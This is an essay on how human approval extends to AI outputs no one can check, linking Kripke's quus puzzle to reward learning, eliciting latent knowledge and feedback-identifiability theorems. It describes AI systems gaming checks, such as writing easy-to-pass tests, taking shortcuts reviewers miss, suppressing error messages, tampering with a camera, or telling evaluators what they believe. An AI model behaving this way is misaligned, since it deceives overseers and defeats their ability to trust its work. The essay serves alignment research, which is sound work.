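# What fixes the correct extension of human approval to AI outputs no one can check

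## What is the problem of extending approval past what an evaluator can check?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them want. Some of its definitions rest on human approval. Hubinger's *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology* (2020) calls an agent "impact aligned" if it takes no actions that we would judge to be bad, dangerous or catastrophic. It also applies human judgement to the agent's objective, calling an agent "intent aligned" if perfect pursuit of the objective it appears to have would involve nothing we would judge to be bad. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) counts an AI system as misaligned when its outputs cause harm for reasons its designers would not endorse, provided those reasons lie in the system or its training and not in outside circumstances it could not have known about.

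The *evaluator* is the person or group whose approval such a definition appeals to, or whose approval developers use to train a system. A *verdict* is the evaluator's approval or disapproval of one output. Both definitions use the word "would", so they cover actions that nobody has judged and perhaps nobody ever will. They therefore depend on verdicts that do not yet exist.

Training depends on such verdicts too. The standard method for language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides into three stages. Developers first fine-tune a model on examples of good answers. The model then writes several answers to the same request, people compare them, and a separate "reward model" learns to predict which answer people prefer. Finally, the developers optimise the original model against the reward model's scores, usually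 with a penalty that keeps it close to its starting point. Sometimes another AI model makes the comparisons, which is easier to do at scale, but the trained model may pick up the judge's biases.

People compare a finite number of answers, but a reward model can score any answer. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this step as converting comparative judgements into a learned objective. The objective goes beyond those judgements because it also covers outputs that no one compared. Newer methods such as direct preference optimisation do not use a separate reward model, but they have the same problem because the finished model has to respond to requests unlike any in the comparison data.

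### Checkable and uncheckable cases

Extending approval is often harmless. When a reward model trained on comparisons of short summaries scores a new summary, someone can read the article and the summary and check whether the score was fair. The new summary is a *checkable case*, meaning an output whose merits the evaluator can establish with the time, knowledge and tools they have. Any other output is an *uncheckable case*, even if the evaluator would still give a verdict on it.

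*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns et al., 2023) gives the example of a model that produces a million lines of extremely complicated code. People could not reliably tell whether the code follows the user's intentions, whether it is safe to run, or whether the model is answering questions about it honestly. The DeepMind plan gives a legal example, a contract of several thousand pages that even expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify. Because the main obstacle with the contract is time, better tools can extend what lawyers can check. If a second AI points to a flaw in a few lines of the contract, a lawyer can quickly judge whether it is right.

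People often give verdicts without checking. Software projects offer some evidence of this because they record who reviewed each "pull request", a proposed change to the code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had written for popular projects. Among those with a recorded review, AI agents alone reviewed about 59% and humans alone about 10%. These records would miss maintainers who looked at a change without commenting, as some may have done. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) cites other studies of such projects, in which many agent-written changes received no human review and people often steered the agent instead of independently inspecting its code. Most of these changes were probably checkable, and busy people did not check them. The figures still show that acceptance can be a poor sign of inspection, even for work that people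 are able to inspect.

An evaluator who can't check an output must judge it mainly by how it appears. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) warns that when AI capabilities exceed people's ability to evaluate them, feedback may reward behaviour that looks good but is undesirable, such as misleading information and sycophancy.

If a rule for approving outputs also covers cases the evaluator can't check, its verdicts on those cases are its *extension of approval*. Many rules match every verdict the evaluator has given on checkable cases but differ on the rest. What, if anything, makes one of these extensions the correct one?

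### Wittgenstein's pupil

Ludwig Wittgenstein raised the same question about arithmetic in his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), using an example that Ginsborg (2020) describes in detail in *Wittgenstein on Going On*. A pupil has learned to write the series of natural numbers and to continue other series on command. Given the order "+2", he correctly writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000. When his teacher asks him to continue past 1000, he writes 1004, 1008, 1012.

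The teacher tells the pupil to look at what he is doing, but the pupil does not see the problem. He thought this was how he was supposed to do it, and he might even point to the series and say, "But I went on in the same way!" Repeating the old examples does not help, because the pupil accepts all of them. Wittgenstein suggests that this person naturally understands "+2" as we would understand the order "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000 ..."

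Wittgenstein considers the reply that the right step is the one the teacher meant. He asks whether the teacher, when giving the order, also meant that the pupil should write 1868 after 1866, and 100036 after 100034. The teacher presumably thought of neither step. If a step were correct only when the teacher had thought of it, hardly any step would be correct.

Philosophers still disagree about what the story shows. Ginsborg places Michael Dummett, Crispin Wright and Saul Kripke in a tradition of reading it as a challenge to our ordinary idea of following a rule. John McDowell reads it as an attack on a mistaken picture of that idea, in which grasping a rule always requires interpreting it. Ginsborg herself thinks the pupil makes a more basic mistake than breaking a rule, which is to write something that doesn't fit what he did before.

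### Kripke's sceptic

Kripke, an American philosopher, gave the puzzle its best-known form in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He presented the argument as Wittgenstein's work had struck him, without vouching for it as a reading of Wittgenstein or endorsing it himself. Suppose that a woman has never added numbers as large as 57. Somebody asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have answered 5. By "plus", the sceptic suggests, she has always meant a different function, *quus*:

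x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

All of her past sums fit quus as well as they fit addition. The choice of 57 doesn't matter. Everyone has added only finitely many numbers, so for each person there are infinitely many functions that match all their past sums but differ from addition on sums they haven't done.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* separates two ways in which "125" can be correct. It is correct arithmetically because 125 is the sum of 68 and 57. It is also correct as an answer to the question "68 + 57?" if the woman uses "+" to mean addition. The sceptic accepts that "125" is correct in the first way and disputes only whether it is correct in the second.

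As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains, Kripke lets the woman remember her past use perfectly and know every fact about her mind and behaviour that might bear on what she meant. He excludes no kind of fact in advance, so most commentators take the challenge to be about whether any fact makes it true that she meant addition, not whether she could discover it. If she cannot point to such a fact even under these conditions, the sceptic concludes that there is none.

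She may object that she learned a general instruction rather than a list of sums, and that it covers 68 and 57 like any other pair of numbers. The sceptic replies that she has applied the instruction, too, to only finitely many cases, and that its terms can be given deviant readings just as "plus" can. A further instruction for interpreting the first would have the same problem.

The argument also applies outside mathematics. Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, recalls Kripke's example of a "tabair", which is any table not found at the base of the Eiffel Tower, or any chair found there. If someone has never seen furniture at the base of the Eiffel Tower, their past use of "table" fits both "table" and "tabair". Alternative meanings can be constructed in the same way for terms like "safe", "helpful" and "good answer".

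Kripke thought the quus hypothesis "absolutely wild" and had no doubt that it was false, but he argued that if it is false, some fact must make it false. He found it intolerable to conclude that nobody means anything by any word, and he offered a solution based on agreement within a community of speakers.

Several writers have applied these ideas to machines. *Morality, Machines and the Interpretation Problem* (2021) draws on Wittgenstein to raise the worry that an advanced machine may find valid readings of our rules that "we do not approve of". Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, apply plus and quus to language models, with the training data in place of the woman's past sums. They distinguish the argument from David Hume's more general doubt about induction, because Kripke's target is the idea that past use fixes meaning. The distinction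 matters for approval because a person may be quite confident that the evaluator will go on approving as she always has, and still not know which of several continuations would count as doing so.

### Two conditions on an answer

Kripke held that any reply to the sceptic must meet two conditions. The *extensionality condition* is that whatever fixes a rule must determine the correct answer in every case. If the woman means addition, whatever makes that true must determine 4 for 2 + 2, 110 for 55 + 55, 125 for 68 + 57, and the correct answers to sums that no one will ever attempt. The *normativity condition* is that whatever fixes the rule must show what she should answer, not only what she will answer. In Kripke's words, it must "show how I am justified" in answering 125; otherwise her response is arbitrary, even if she always gives it. Philosophers have long disputed whether meaning itself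 carries an "ought", but the word "mistake" has no use unless there is some difference between a correct answer and a merely expected one.

Both conditions also apply to approval. An account of what fixes the extension of approval has to yield the correct verdict on the million lines of code as well as on the short summary, and it has to explain why the evaluator should give that verdict. A perfect forecast of every button an evaluator will ever press would meet neither condition. It would fail the extensionality condition because it does not cover outputs she never sees. It would also fail the normativity condition, because it gives no basis for saying that she pressed the wrong button when she was tired.

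On the sceptic's behalf, Kripke considered and rejected many candidates, including a special inner experience, a mental image and an irreducible state of meaning addition. The leading candidates for approval are somewhat different. The correct verdict might be the one the evaluator is disposed to give if asked. It might instead be the verdict of an idealised version of her; DeepMind's researchers aim for feedback as good as a person could give if they understood all of the AI's reasons and could reflect without limit. Hard cases might break down into small steps that she can check one at a time. One continuation might be correct because it is simpler or more natural than its rivals. The correct verdict might also depend on what she ought to approve, given the reasons that bear on the case, or on the shared practice of people who correct one another's verdicts.

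### A code reviewer and three rules

In a simple example, a reviewer judges programs written by an AI model. She sees what the user asked for, reads the program, and approves or disapproves. For programs of up to 1,000 lines, she approves exactly those that do what the user asked. No real reviewer is this accurate, but the assumption keeps error and carelessness out of the example. We will consider three rules for approving programs.

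- Rule A approves a program if it does what the user asked, and otherwise disapproves.
- Rule B approves a program if it would satisfy the reviewer on reading, and otherwise disapproves.
- Rule C gives the same verdicts as Rule A up to 1,000 lines. Beyond that it approves any program that passes the tests supplied with it, and disapproves of the rest.

Her record fits all three rules. Among programs of 1,000 lines or fewer, Rule A approves those that do what the user asked, and Rule B approves those that satisfy her on reading. These are the same programs, because she judges programs of this length correctly. Rule C copies Rule A at this length. Ten million more verdicts on short programs would therefore not distinguish the three rules, and formal results on feedback make the limits of such evidence precise.

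Two programs, each 50,000 lines long, show how the rules differ. The first is accounting software with tidy code and sensible comments. It passes its tests and would please the reviewer, but it miscalculates interest in leap years, which none of the tests cover. The second does everything the user asked and passes its tests, but the reviewer cannot follow its structure and would send it back.

| | Reads well, passes its tests, hides a fault | Correct but baffling |
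|---|---|---|
| Rule A (does what the user asked) | Disapproves | Approves |
| Rule B (would satisfy her on reading) | Approves | Disapproves |
| Rule C (Rule A up to 1,000 lines, then the tests) | Approves | Approves |

Each rule in the table gives a different pair of verdicts on the two long programs, and the only pair missing is disapproval of both. A rule that approves a program only if it does what the user asked *and* would satisfy the reviewer on reading rejects both long programs, and it also matches her whole record. Her perfect record on short programs is therefore compatible with every possible combination of verdicts on these two.

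Rule C closely resembles quus. It changes exactly where her record ends, and most people would dismiss it as contrived. It may be less contrived than it looks, since a team that cannot read 50,000 lines may well fall back on the tests. Rule B has no cut-off, and it describes something that a model trained on her verdicts has every opportunity to learn, because each verdict records whether a program satisfied her. Rule B is therefore a concern even for people who dismiss contrived hypotheses.

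The DeepMind plan describes a similar hypothetical case. Programmers review an AI system's code, and the system earns reward according to how many of its pull requests get deployed. That training fits two goals, writing good code and getting pull requests deployed, and the system acquires the second. It writes mediocre tests that are easy to pass and takes shortcuts where its reviewers are unlikely to notice.

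If asked which rule she has been using, the reviewer would very likely say Rule A, that she approves programs that do what the user asked. Her answer is good evidence by everyday standards. Kripke's sceptic will ask what makes her phrase "do what the user asked" cover the leap-year fault in a program longer than any she has judged, and will offer a deviant reading that starts to differ from hers at line 1,001. Even a reader who rejects this scepticism can object that, on short programs, her satisfaction and the program's correctness have always coincided. Her sincere report may therefore describe a preference for correctness over satisfaction that she has never had to act on.

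The program miscalculates interest in leap years whatever anyone thinks of it, and that fact is no more in question here than the sum of 68 and 57 was. The open question is whether that fact or the reviewer's impression of the program determines if her approval is correct. In one respect she is worse off than the woman with the sum, who has a confident answer that the sceptic must argue her out of. That woman can also work the sum out again on paper and will find that everybody else gets 125. The reviewer facing 50,000 lines has either no answer or one that she has reason to distrust.

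### Three separate questions

Discussions of such cases tend to conflate three questions: which rule the model has learned, which rule the evaluator's approval reflects, and which rule we should want.

Researchers can investigate which rule the model has learned by watching what it does with long programs or by studying its internal workings. But establishing that it follows Rule B would not yet show that anything went wrong. The model has learned the reviewer's approval faithfully if that approval embodied Rule B all along, but it has learned a more lenient standard than hers if her approval embodied Rule A. Studying the model's internals cannot settle which rule her approval embodied, because that question is about the reviewer. Kripke's sceptical argument applies to this question about her.

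The rule her approval follows may not be the one we should want. Her approval may follow Rule B, while the firm whose accounts depend on the software wants Rule A. A hospital might want neither, because it could reasonably refuse to run correct software that no one on its staff can understand. It would then prefer the stricter rule that rejects both long programs.

The usual terms for training failures presuppose answers to some of these questions. DeepMind's researchers use "goal misgeneralization" for cases where a system learns an unintended goal that fits the training data and produces undesired outputs in new situations. Calling Rule B unintended assumes that some other rule was intended, and that the intention already covered programs of 50,000 lines. Barman and colleagues similarly contrast Kripke's argument, which concerns what determines the target rule, with older debates about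 neural networks, in which researchers fixed that rule beforehand and asked whether the network had learned it. Testing a code-writing model on very long programs also requires an answer key, and whoever writes the key has to choose between Rule A and its rivals before the test begins.

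## How much can unlimited verdicts on checkable cases settle?

If the code reviewer learns to judge programs of up to 2,000 lines, her new verdicts can eliminate Rule C, which switches to the supplied tests after 1,000 lines, but not a similar rule that switches after 2,000. Rule B is harder to eliminate because it fits her verdicts at every length where the programs that satisfy her are also the ones that work. Researchers have examined the limits of such evidence for question-answering models and for reward models that learn from comparisons.

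### The diamond and the camera

The Alignment Research Center report *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond. The diamond sits in a building full of locks, sensors and machinery too complicated for people to operate, but they can watch the diamond's room through a camera. One part of the system, the predictor, takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the system searches for actions whose predicted footage the second model rates as good.

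That search may find a plan that replaces the diamond with a convincing fake, or one that tampers with the camera. Either way, the footage shows a diamond on its pedestal. But the predictor's internal computation must reflect the tampering in some way, since the predictor could not otherwise have predicted what a tampered camera would show. Christiano and his co-authors therefore propose adding a "reporter", a second output that draws on the same computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

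People can supply reliable training answers for the reporter only in cases where they can tell what happened. The obvious plan is to create these checkable cases by letting a weak AI operate the building, so that people can follow its actions and spot its clumsy attempts at tampering. The developers then hope the reporter will keep answering correctly when a stronger AI takes over.

To show how the plan could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human evaluator both reason with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables linked by probabilities. Their variables differ. The evaluator has a variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor might have a separate variable for what occupies each point in space. Two kinds of reporter could then emerge from training:

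- A *direct translator* searches the predictor's points for the diamond and converts the result into the evaluator's terms. It reports what the model itself takes to be true.
- An *evaluation simulator*, which the 2021 report calls a human simulator, uses only the footage and the actions. It works out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that answer.

In training, the evaluator's beliefs are correct, so both reporters give the same answers. They therefore have the same loss, the error score that training uses to adjust a model. Their answers differ when a strong AI swaps the diamond for a fake that no person could detect. The direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the evaluation simulator answers that it is still there.

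These reporters closely match Rule A and Rule B. One difference is that a direct translator can be wrong even when it translates faithfully, because it passes on the predictor's errors.

### Better-informed evaluators

It might seem that the developers only need better labels. Christiano and colleagues consider three ways to get them.

A person could operate the building, try to fool other people who are watching, and then label the results. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could find by looking. The operator exploits one, while an observer checks three others and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer will give the wrong answer, so training will favour the direct translator over it. But training will not favour the direct translator over a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer, who checks all hundred. That reporter will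 still miss an attack based on some fact about transistors that no human understands.

AI assistants could teach the operator such facts. Christiano and colleagues grant, for the sake of argument, that the assistants are capable and honest, but reply that training a neural network may discover things with far less computation than any process that ends in a person understanding them. With a fixed computing budget, a strong AI might therefore always exploit something that even the best-taught evaluator does not know.

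In the most speculative proposal in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge", people would adopt whichever Bayes net best predicts the footage. This would close the gap in knowledge, but the best net may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber", so people could use it to predict footage and still not know how to answer the question about the diamond.

Better labels remove some bad reporters at each stage, but a simulator of the improved evaluator replaces the simulator of the old one. Christiano and colleagues therefore conclude that developers also need a way to make training prefer the direct translator to the simulator when both fit the data. A preference for simpler rules is one candidate.

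Christiano and colleagues look for a training plan that would work however the predictor reasons, and they reject a plan as soon as they can describe one plausible case in which it fails. Such a case shows that training could produce a simulator, but not how often it would. They find it plausible at first sight that the most natural way to answer is to translate the predictor's understanding. They also leave borderline cases aside and consider only questions with clear answers, such as whether the diamond is in the room.

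### What endless comparisons reveal

Training on an evaluator's comparisons raises a similar problem about what she values. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out exactly how much unlimited comparisons can reveal about her values when she sees only part of what happened.

Call a full sequence of events a *history*. The evaluator's *return function*, G, gives each history a number, its return, which measures how good it is by her lights. In the simplest case she sees two histories, s and t, in full and chooses between them. Lang and colleagues use a standard model of such choices, on which she prefers s with probability

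σ(β(G(s) − G(t))), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The positive number β measures how consistently she picks the better history. If the returns are equal, she chooses each history half the time, and the further apart they are, the more reliably she picks the better one. Her inconsistency helps us learn her values, because the frequencies of her choices show how much better one history is than another. If she always picked the better history, we could learn only how she ranks them.

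Unlimited comparisons determine these frequencies. Because σ never gives the same output for two different inputs, a learner who knows β can calculate the difference in returns from each frequency. Those differences determine G up to an added constant, which does not affect which behaviour is best. So if the evaluator sees everything and chooses as the model describes, unlimited comparisons settle what an AI system should do.

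Now suppose she sees only an *observation* of each history, such as a log file or some camera footage. Several histories may produce the same observation, so she has to form a belief about which one occurred. Lang and colleagues collect these beliefs in a matrix, B, with a row for each observation and a column for each history. Each entry is the probability she gives to that history after that observation. Multiplying B by G gives the return she expects after each observation. Her choices depend on G only through these expected returns, BG.

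The theorem follows in a few steps:

1. The frequencies of her choices reveal the differences between her expected returns, which fixes BG up to a constant.
2. Suppose that another return function, H, would lead to the same choices. Then BH and BG differ only by some constant, c.
3. Each row of B consists of probabilities that sum to 1, so averaging a constant gives back the same constant. It follows that B(H − G − c) = 0.
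4. The functions that B turns into zero make up its *kernel*, written ker B. They assign gains and losses to histories that cancel out, on average, under every belief the evaluator forms.
5. Lang and colleagues also assume that a history's return is the sum of rewards for the states it passes through, with later rewards possibly counting for less. They write Γ for the operation that turns rewards into returns, and im Γ, the *image* of Γ, for all the return functions that can arise in this way. Since H and G must both belong to im Γ, so must the difference between them.

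Unlimited comparisons therefore determine G up to adding a constant and a function that lies in both ker B and im Γ. Lang and colleagues call this overlap the *ambiguity*. If it contains only zero, the comparisons determine the evaluator's values up to a constant. Otherwise, a learner cannot identify the right return function from her choices, even with infinite data and a perfect model of how she chooses.

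### A small case

In some problems each history is a single state, so its return is the reward for that state. Every return function then belongs to im Γ, and only the evaluator's beliefs limit what we can learn from her choices.

Suppose the code reviewer sees a report that a program has passed its tests. The program may be sound or have a hidden fault, and the report is the same either way. Whenever she reads it, she assigns a probability of 0.8 to the program being sound and 0.2 to it being faulty. The table gives three possible sets of values for her.

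| | Return if sound | Return if faulty | Expected return at 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minds hidden faults a great deal | 10 | −10 | 8 − 2 = 6 |
| Does not care about what she can't see | 6 | 6 | 4.8 + 1.2 = 6 |
| Prefers the faulty program | 5 | 10 | 4 + 2 = 6 |

Suppose she compares this report with an outcome that she can identify with certainty and that has a return of 4. If β is 1, she will prefer the report with probability σ(2), or about 88% of the time, whichever row describes her, and even a million comparisons would give the same figure. But the first and third rows rank the two programs in opposite orders, so an AI system that learned the third row would do best by deliberately writing faulty programs.

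The difference between those two rows is −5 for the sound program and +20 for the faulty one. It averages to zero, since 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 20 = 0, so it belongs to ker B. Any returns x and y with 0.8x + 0.2y = 6 would fit her choices equally well.

Few people would think she holds the values in the third row. The second row is more troubling because, like Rule B, it assigns the same value to everything that looks the same to her. The comparisons cannot distinguish it from the first row, which describes someone who cares whether the program works.

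### When the ambiguity disappears

Histories that look alike do not always leave ambiguity. Lang and colleagues describe an AI assistant that has to install Python and may then install NumPy, a Python package. A successful NumPy installation leaves no message in the log, so when the log mentions only Python, the evaluator can't tell whether the assistant also installed NumPy or stopped after Python. Her beliefs alone do not determine the returns of these two histories, because a higher return for one can offset a lower return for the other.

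The assumption about rewards lets a learner resolve the ambiguity. The evaluator can identify three other histories from their logs. In one, the assistant stops at once. In another, it tries to install NumPy without Python, fails, and stops. In the third, it installs Python, fails to install NumPy, and stops. Comparing the first two histories shows how much worse a failed installation is than an idle moment. The learner can use that difference to replace the failure in the third history with an idle moment, which gives the return for installing Python and then stopping. The learner can then work out the return for the silent success from the evaluator's average for the ambiguous log.

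This reasoning assumes that a failure, or an idle moment, is worth the same wherever it occurs. A sceptic like Kripke's could propose an evaluator who values an idle moment differently once Python is in place. Her values would fit all the same choices, but the theorem excludes them because they are not in im Γ. The comparisons therefore settle the matter only given an assumption about what her values can be like, which is reasonable but does not come from her verdicts.

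Lang and colleagues give another example in which the same assumption isn't enough. An assistant installs a graphics driver and then CUDA, a set of programming tools, and it can suppress error messages. If the installation succeeds, the log looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the evaluator's choices reveal only an average of the returns for the two kinds of success. If she thinks them equally likely, a return function could add 100 to success with suppressed errors and subtract 100 from success without suppression, and her choices would stay the same. An assistant trained on that function would gain by hiding its errors, even though the learner's model of her beliefs was perfect.

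An evaluator's comparisons can also reveal her values when she never finds out what happened. In one of the paper's examples, two outcomes have returns of −1 and 2, and she receives a signal about which one occurred that is right two thirds of the time. After a bad signal she expects (2/3) × (−1) + (1/3) × 2 = 0, and after a good one she expects 1. Her choices reveal this difference of 1. A learner who knows how far she trusts the signal can calculate that the true difference is 3. None of these cases is checkable, because she can't establish which outcome she is judging, but her verdicts together determine how much she values each outcome.

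This works because the signal shifts her beliefs. With the test report, they were always 0.8 and 0.2. If some further clue sometimes moved them to 0.5 and 0.5, the three sets of values in the table would give expected returns of 0, 6 and 7.5, and her choices would distinguish them. An evaluator's verdicts can therefore be informative even when she can't see the truth, but only if her evidence varies with it.

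Even then, the model assumes that her verdicts are about what she thinks happened. Someone who liked certain reports without caring what had happened could give each report a value equal to the expected return and make exactly the same choices. Rule A and Rule B differ on whether the reviewer approves of sound programs or of reassuring reports, and the model assumes an answer to that question before she makes any comparisons.

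### Not knowing what the evaluator believes

The theorem also assumes that the learner knows B. Standard training methods treat the evaluator as if she saw everything. Lang and colleagues show that, when each history always produces the same observation, this leads the learner to mistake how good a history looks to her for how good it is. In four versions of their software examples, a learner that made this mistake never found the best behaviour, while a learner with the correct B found it in three. The researchers attribute one of those three successes to luck because their theory predicted that some ambiguity would remain.

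Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs B produce only small errors in the inferred returns. But a learner can't recover both the beliefs and the values from the same choices without further assumptions. For example, an expected return of 6 could come from a trusting reviewer who hates hidden faults, with a return of 10 and a belief of 0.8 for no hidden fault, and a return of −10 and a belief of 0.2 for a hidden fault. It could also come from a suspicious reviewer who minds hidden faults much less, with returns of 10 and 2 and a belief of 0.5 for each case.

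We also may not know how closely the evaluator pays attention. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that comparisons alone are generally not enough to distinguish what people value from what they notice and what they choose by default. If people choose each of two answers about half the time, the answers may be equally good, or the difference between them may be hard to spot. Standard reward models treat the answers as nearly equal in value in both cases. In a case study of perceptual comparisons, response times and eye movements provided information about the size of the difference that the choices did not. Even an unlimited record of the evaluator's verdicts would not include this evidence.

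Writing down a person's beliefs about every possible history is also unrealistic. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replace histories with *features*, the general properties that a person cares about, such as whether a proof is correct. A history's return is the sum of its features, each multiplied by how much the person values it. The evaluator judges by the features she believes are present. This version also covers an evaluator who sees everything but still cannot judge it, such as someone reading a proof that is too hard for her. Lang and Forré recall an early experiment in which people watched a video of a simulated robot hand and thought it had grasped a ball, when the hand was only in front of the ball. A learner that accounted for this mistake could credit their approval to grasping the ball, which they thought they saw.

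In this framework, the ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs about her observations vary enough to cover, in combination, every mixture of features that can occur. Lang and Forré call such a belief model *complete*. They also show that the learner can use different features from the evaluator's, provided that a linear translation converts them into hers and is consistent with what she believes about each observation. They suggest that the internal representations of large AI models might supply such features, but they have not tested this.

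Completeness shows that the code reviewer's record lacks cases that separate the features she might value. Suppose that the only feature is whether a program does what the user asked. Her verdicts on short programs show how much she values it, and applying the same value to programs of 50,000 lines gives Rule A. Now add a second feature, whether a program satisfies her on reading. The two features coincide in all the short programs, so her verdicts reveal only their combined value. Those verdicts fit both Rule A, which puts all of that value on the first feature, and Rule B, which puts all of it on the second.

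Asking for her verdicts on long programs would not help either if she believes that whatever satisfies her is correct and whatever baffles her is wrong, because the two features would still coincide in her beliefs. Completeness thus depends on the learner's initial list of features. A list containing only correctness gives Rule A only because it leaves out the rival feature.

### Two impossibility theorems

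In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) study question-answering models and prove theorems that formalize the worry about evaluation simulators. They represent training with causal influence diagrams, whose arrows show causal effects, the information a model has when it answers, and what determines its reward. If the evaluator can't observe a fact, no arrow runs directly from that fact to the reward.

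In this setting, the evaluator forms a best guess at the answer to each question. The model earns 1 if its answer matches that guess and 0 otherwise. A model is *honest* if it always gives the answer most probable according to its own representation of the world. It is *robustly capable* in a set of situations if it earns the highest possible expected reward in each.

The first theorem concerns evaluators who make *learnable mistakes*, meaning that in some training situation the model's best guess about the truth differs from its best guess about what the evaluator will say. For example, a reviewer might always overlook faults in the handling of leap years that the model can detect. To earn the full reward, the model has to call the faulty program correct. Friedl and colleagues prove that when an evaluator makes learnable mistakes, every robustly capable model is an evaluation simulator.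 Random slips need not have this effect, because a model can't predict them and may still do best by giving its best guess about the truth.

The theorem covers only models that earn the maximum reward, which real training may not produce. It also requires some technical conditions, including that the model's answer does not change the facts it is asked about. Within those limits, it implies that real evaluators are in a worse position than the imaginary code reviewer, who never erred on short programs. If an evaluator makes predictable mistakes, Rule B fits her record better than Rule A does, and more verdicts of the same kind strengthen the case for Rule B. Anyone who still regards Rule A as correct has to treat some of her verdicts as wrong. They cannot justify this by appealing to agreement with her verdicts, because Rule A agrees with them less than Rule B does.

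The second theorem holds even if the evaluator is perfect during training, as long as she would make mistakes in some situation outside it. Friedl and colleagues compare a model whose goal is to give the answer best supported by the evidence with one whose goal is to give the answer the evaluator believes. In training these answers are always the same, so the same behaviour is best for both goals. Where the evaluator would err, the first model gives the true answer and the second repeats her mistake. A training method that may produce any robustly capable model may therefore produce an evaluation simulator.

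The main premise is that training is *indifferent* between models that do equally well. Friedl and colleagues call a method indifferent between two models if, for all the developers know, it might produce either. Likewise, "may" in the theorem means only that the developers can't rule an outcome out. It does not mean that the two outcomes are equally likely, or that an evaluation simulator is likely at all.

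Given that premise, the conclusion is not very surprising. If training might produce any model with a perfect score, and an evaluation simulator has a perfect score, then training might produce an evaluation simulator. The theorem is useful mainly because it shows that a solution would have to come from knowledge about the training method. Developers might learn that their method reliably produces honest models, in which case the premise would no longer hold. Without such knowledge, adding more correct answers from the same range of situations will not help.

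Friedl and colleagues also assume that the evaluator and the model divide the world into the same variables, and that each question refers unambiguously to one of them. They therefore assume that "Is this program correct?" already has a definite meaning for programs nobody can check. Their theorems are about underdetermination, that is, whether the evidence is enough to identify the right answer. They don't address whether a right answer exists.

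### Looking beyond the answers

The impossibility result applies to training whose feedback depends only on a model's behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods instead, which examine a model's internal workings. Two reporters may reach the same answer in different ways. Asked about the diamond, a direct translator uses the predictor's information about where the diamond is, while an evaluation simulator uses the footage to work out what a person would conclude. A researcher who could trace these computations might tell the reporters apart on an easy question, before their answers differed.

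To do so, the researcher has to recognise which part of the predictor represents the diamond. If they choose a part because it matches people's answers on checkable cases, they may pick one that represents what people *believe* about the diamond, since that part would match those answers just as well. The researcher needs other evidence, such as how the predictor's forecasts change when the chosen part is altered.

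*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes another way to use what a model already represents. It cites earlier findings that language models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct, and that patterns in their internal activity that track truth can be found without labelled answers. During training, the model is given judgements from evaluators of varying quality and told how good the oversight was in each case. After training, developers ask it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. The hope is that the model will learn how judgements change as oversight improves and will continue the trend.

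Developers who collect judgements from evaluators of varying quality can detect a rule that copies one weak evaluator, because her verdicts will differ from those of a better one. But if the training data contain no ideal evaluator, they do not settle how the trend from weaker to better evaluators should continue. When asked for an ideal evaluator's verdict, one model might predict the verdict of someone who makes no mistakes, and another the verdict of someone as good as the best evaluator in training. Both models would fit every judgement the developers supplied.

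## Is there a right extension that we do not know, or no right extension?

The theorems about feedback assume that the evaluator already has a definite standard and that the questions put to a model have definite meanings. On these assumptions, there is a fact about which rule is correct, and a learner who can't tell Rule A from Rule B doesn't know it. Kripke's sceptic doubts that there is such a fact. He would agree that both rules fit the code reviewer's verdicts, and then ask what makes either rule the standard she was applying.

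He suspects *indeterminacy*, the view that no fact makes one of the rules the right one, which is a stronger claim than underdetermination. If the reviewer has a standard for long programs that we don't know, developers can look for better evidence of it. If she has none, somebody has to decide what the standard will be.

### Hume, Goodman and Kripke

David Hume asked why we are entitled to expect unobserved cases to resemble observed ones. Applied to the reviewer, his problem is whether she will keep judging programs as she has so far. Anyone who knew every fact about her, including her future, would know the answer.

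The American philosopher Nelson Goodman sharpened the problem by inventing the word "grue". Something is grue if it is green before a chosen time t and blue from then on. Every emerald examined before t fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the two claims predict different colours afterwards. Saying that the future will resemble the past is therefore no use unless we say in what respect. Rule C, read as a forecast of the reviewer's behaviour, is a hypothesis like "all emeralds are grue", since it predicts that she will switch to the supplied tests after line 1,000. Again, someone who knew the future would know which forecast was true.

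Kripke's problem remains even for that person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies it to the same pair of words by asking what makes "green" mean green and not grue. Suppose that after t a woman calls a still-green emerald "green". She is right if she has always meant green, but mistaken if she has always meant grue. We still don't know which she meant, even though we know the stone's colour and the word she used.

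The same thing happens if the reviewer reads the accounting program with the leap-year fault, likes it and approves it. She applied her standard correctly if it is Rule B and made a mistake if it is Rule A. A forecaster who predicted her verdict perfectly would not know which had happened.

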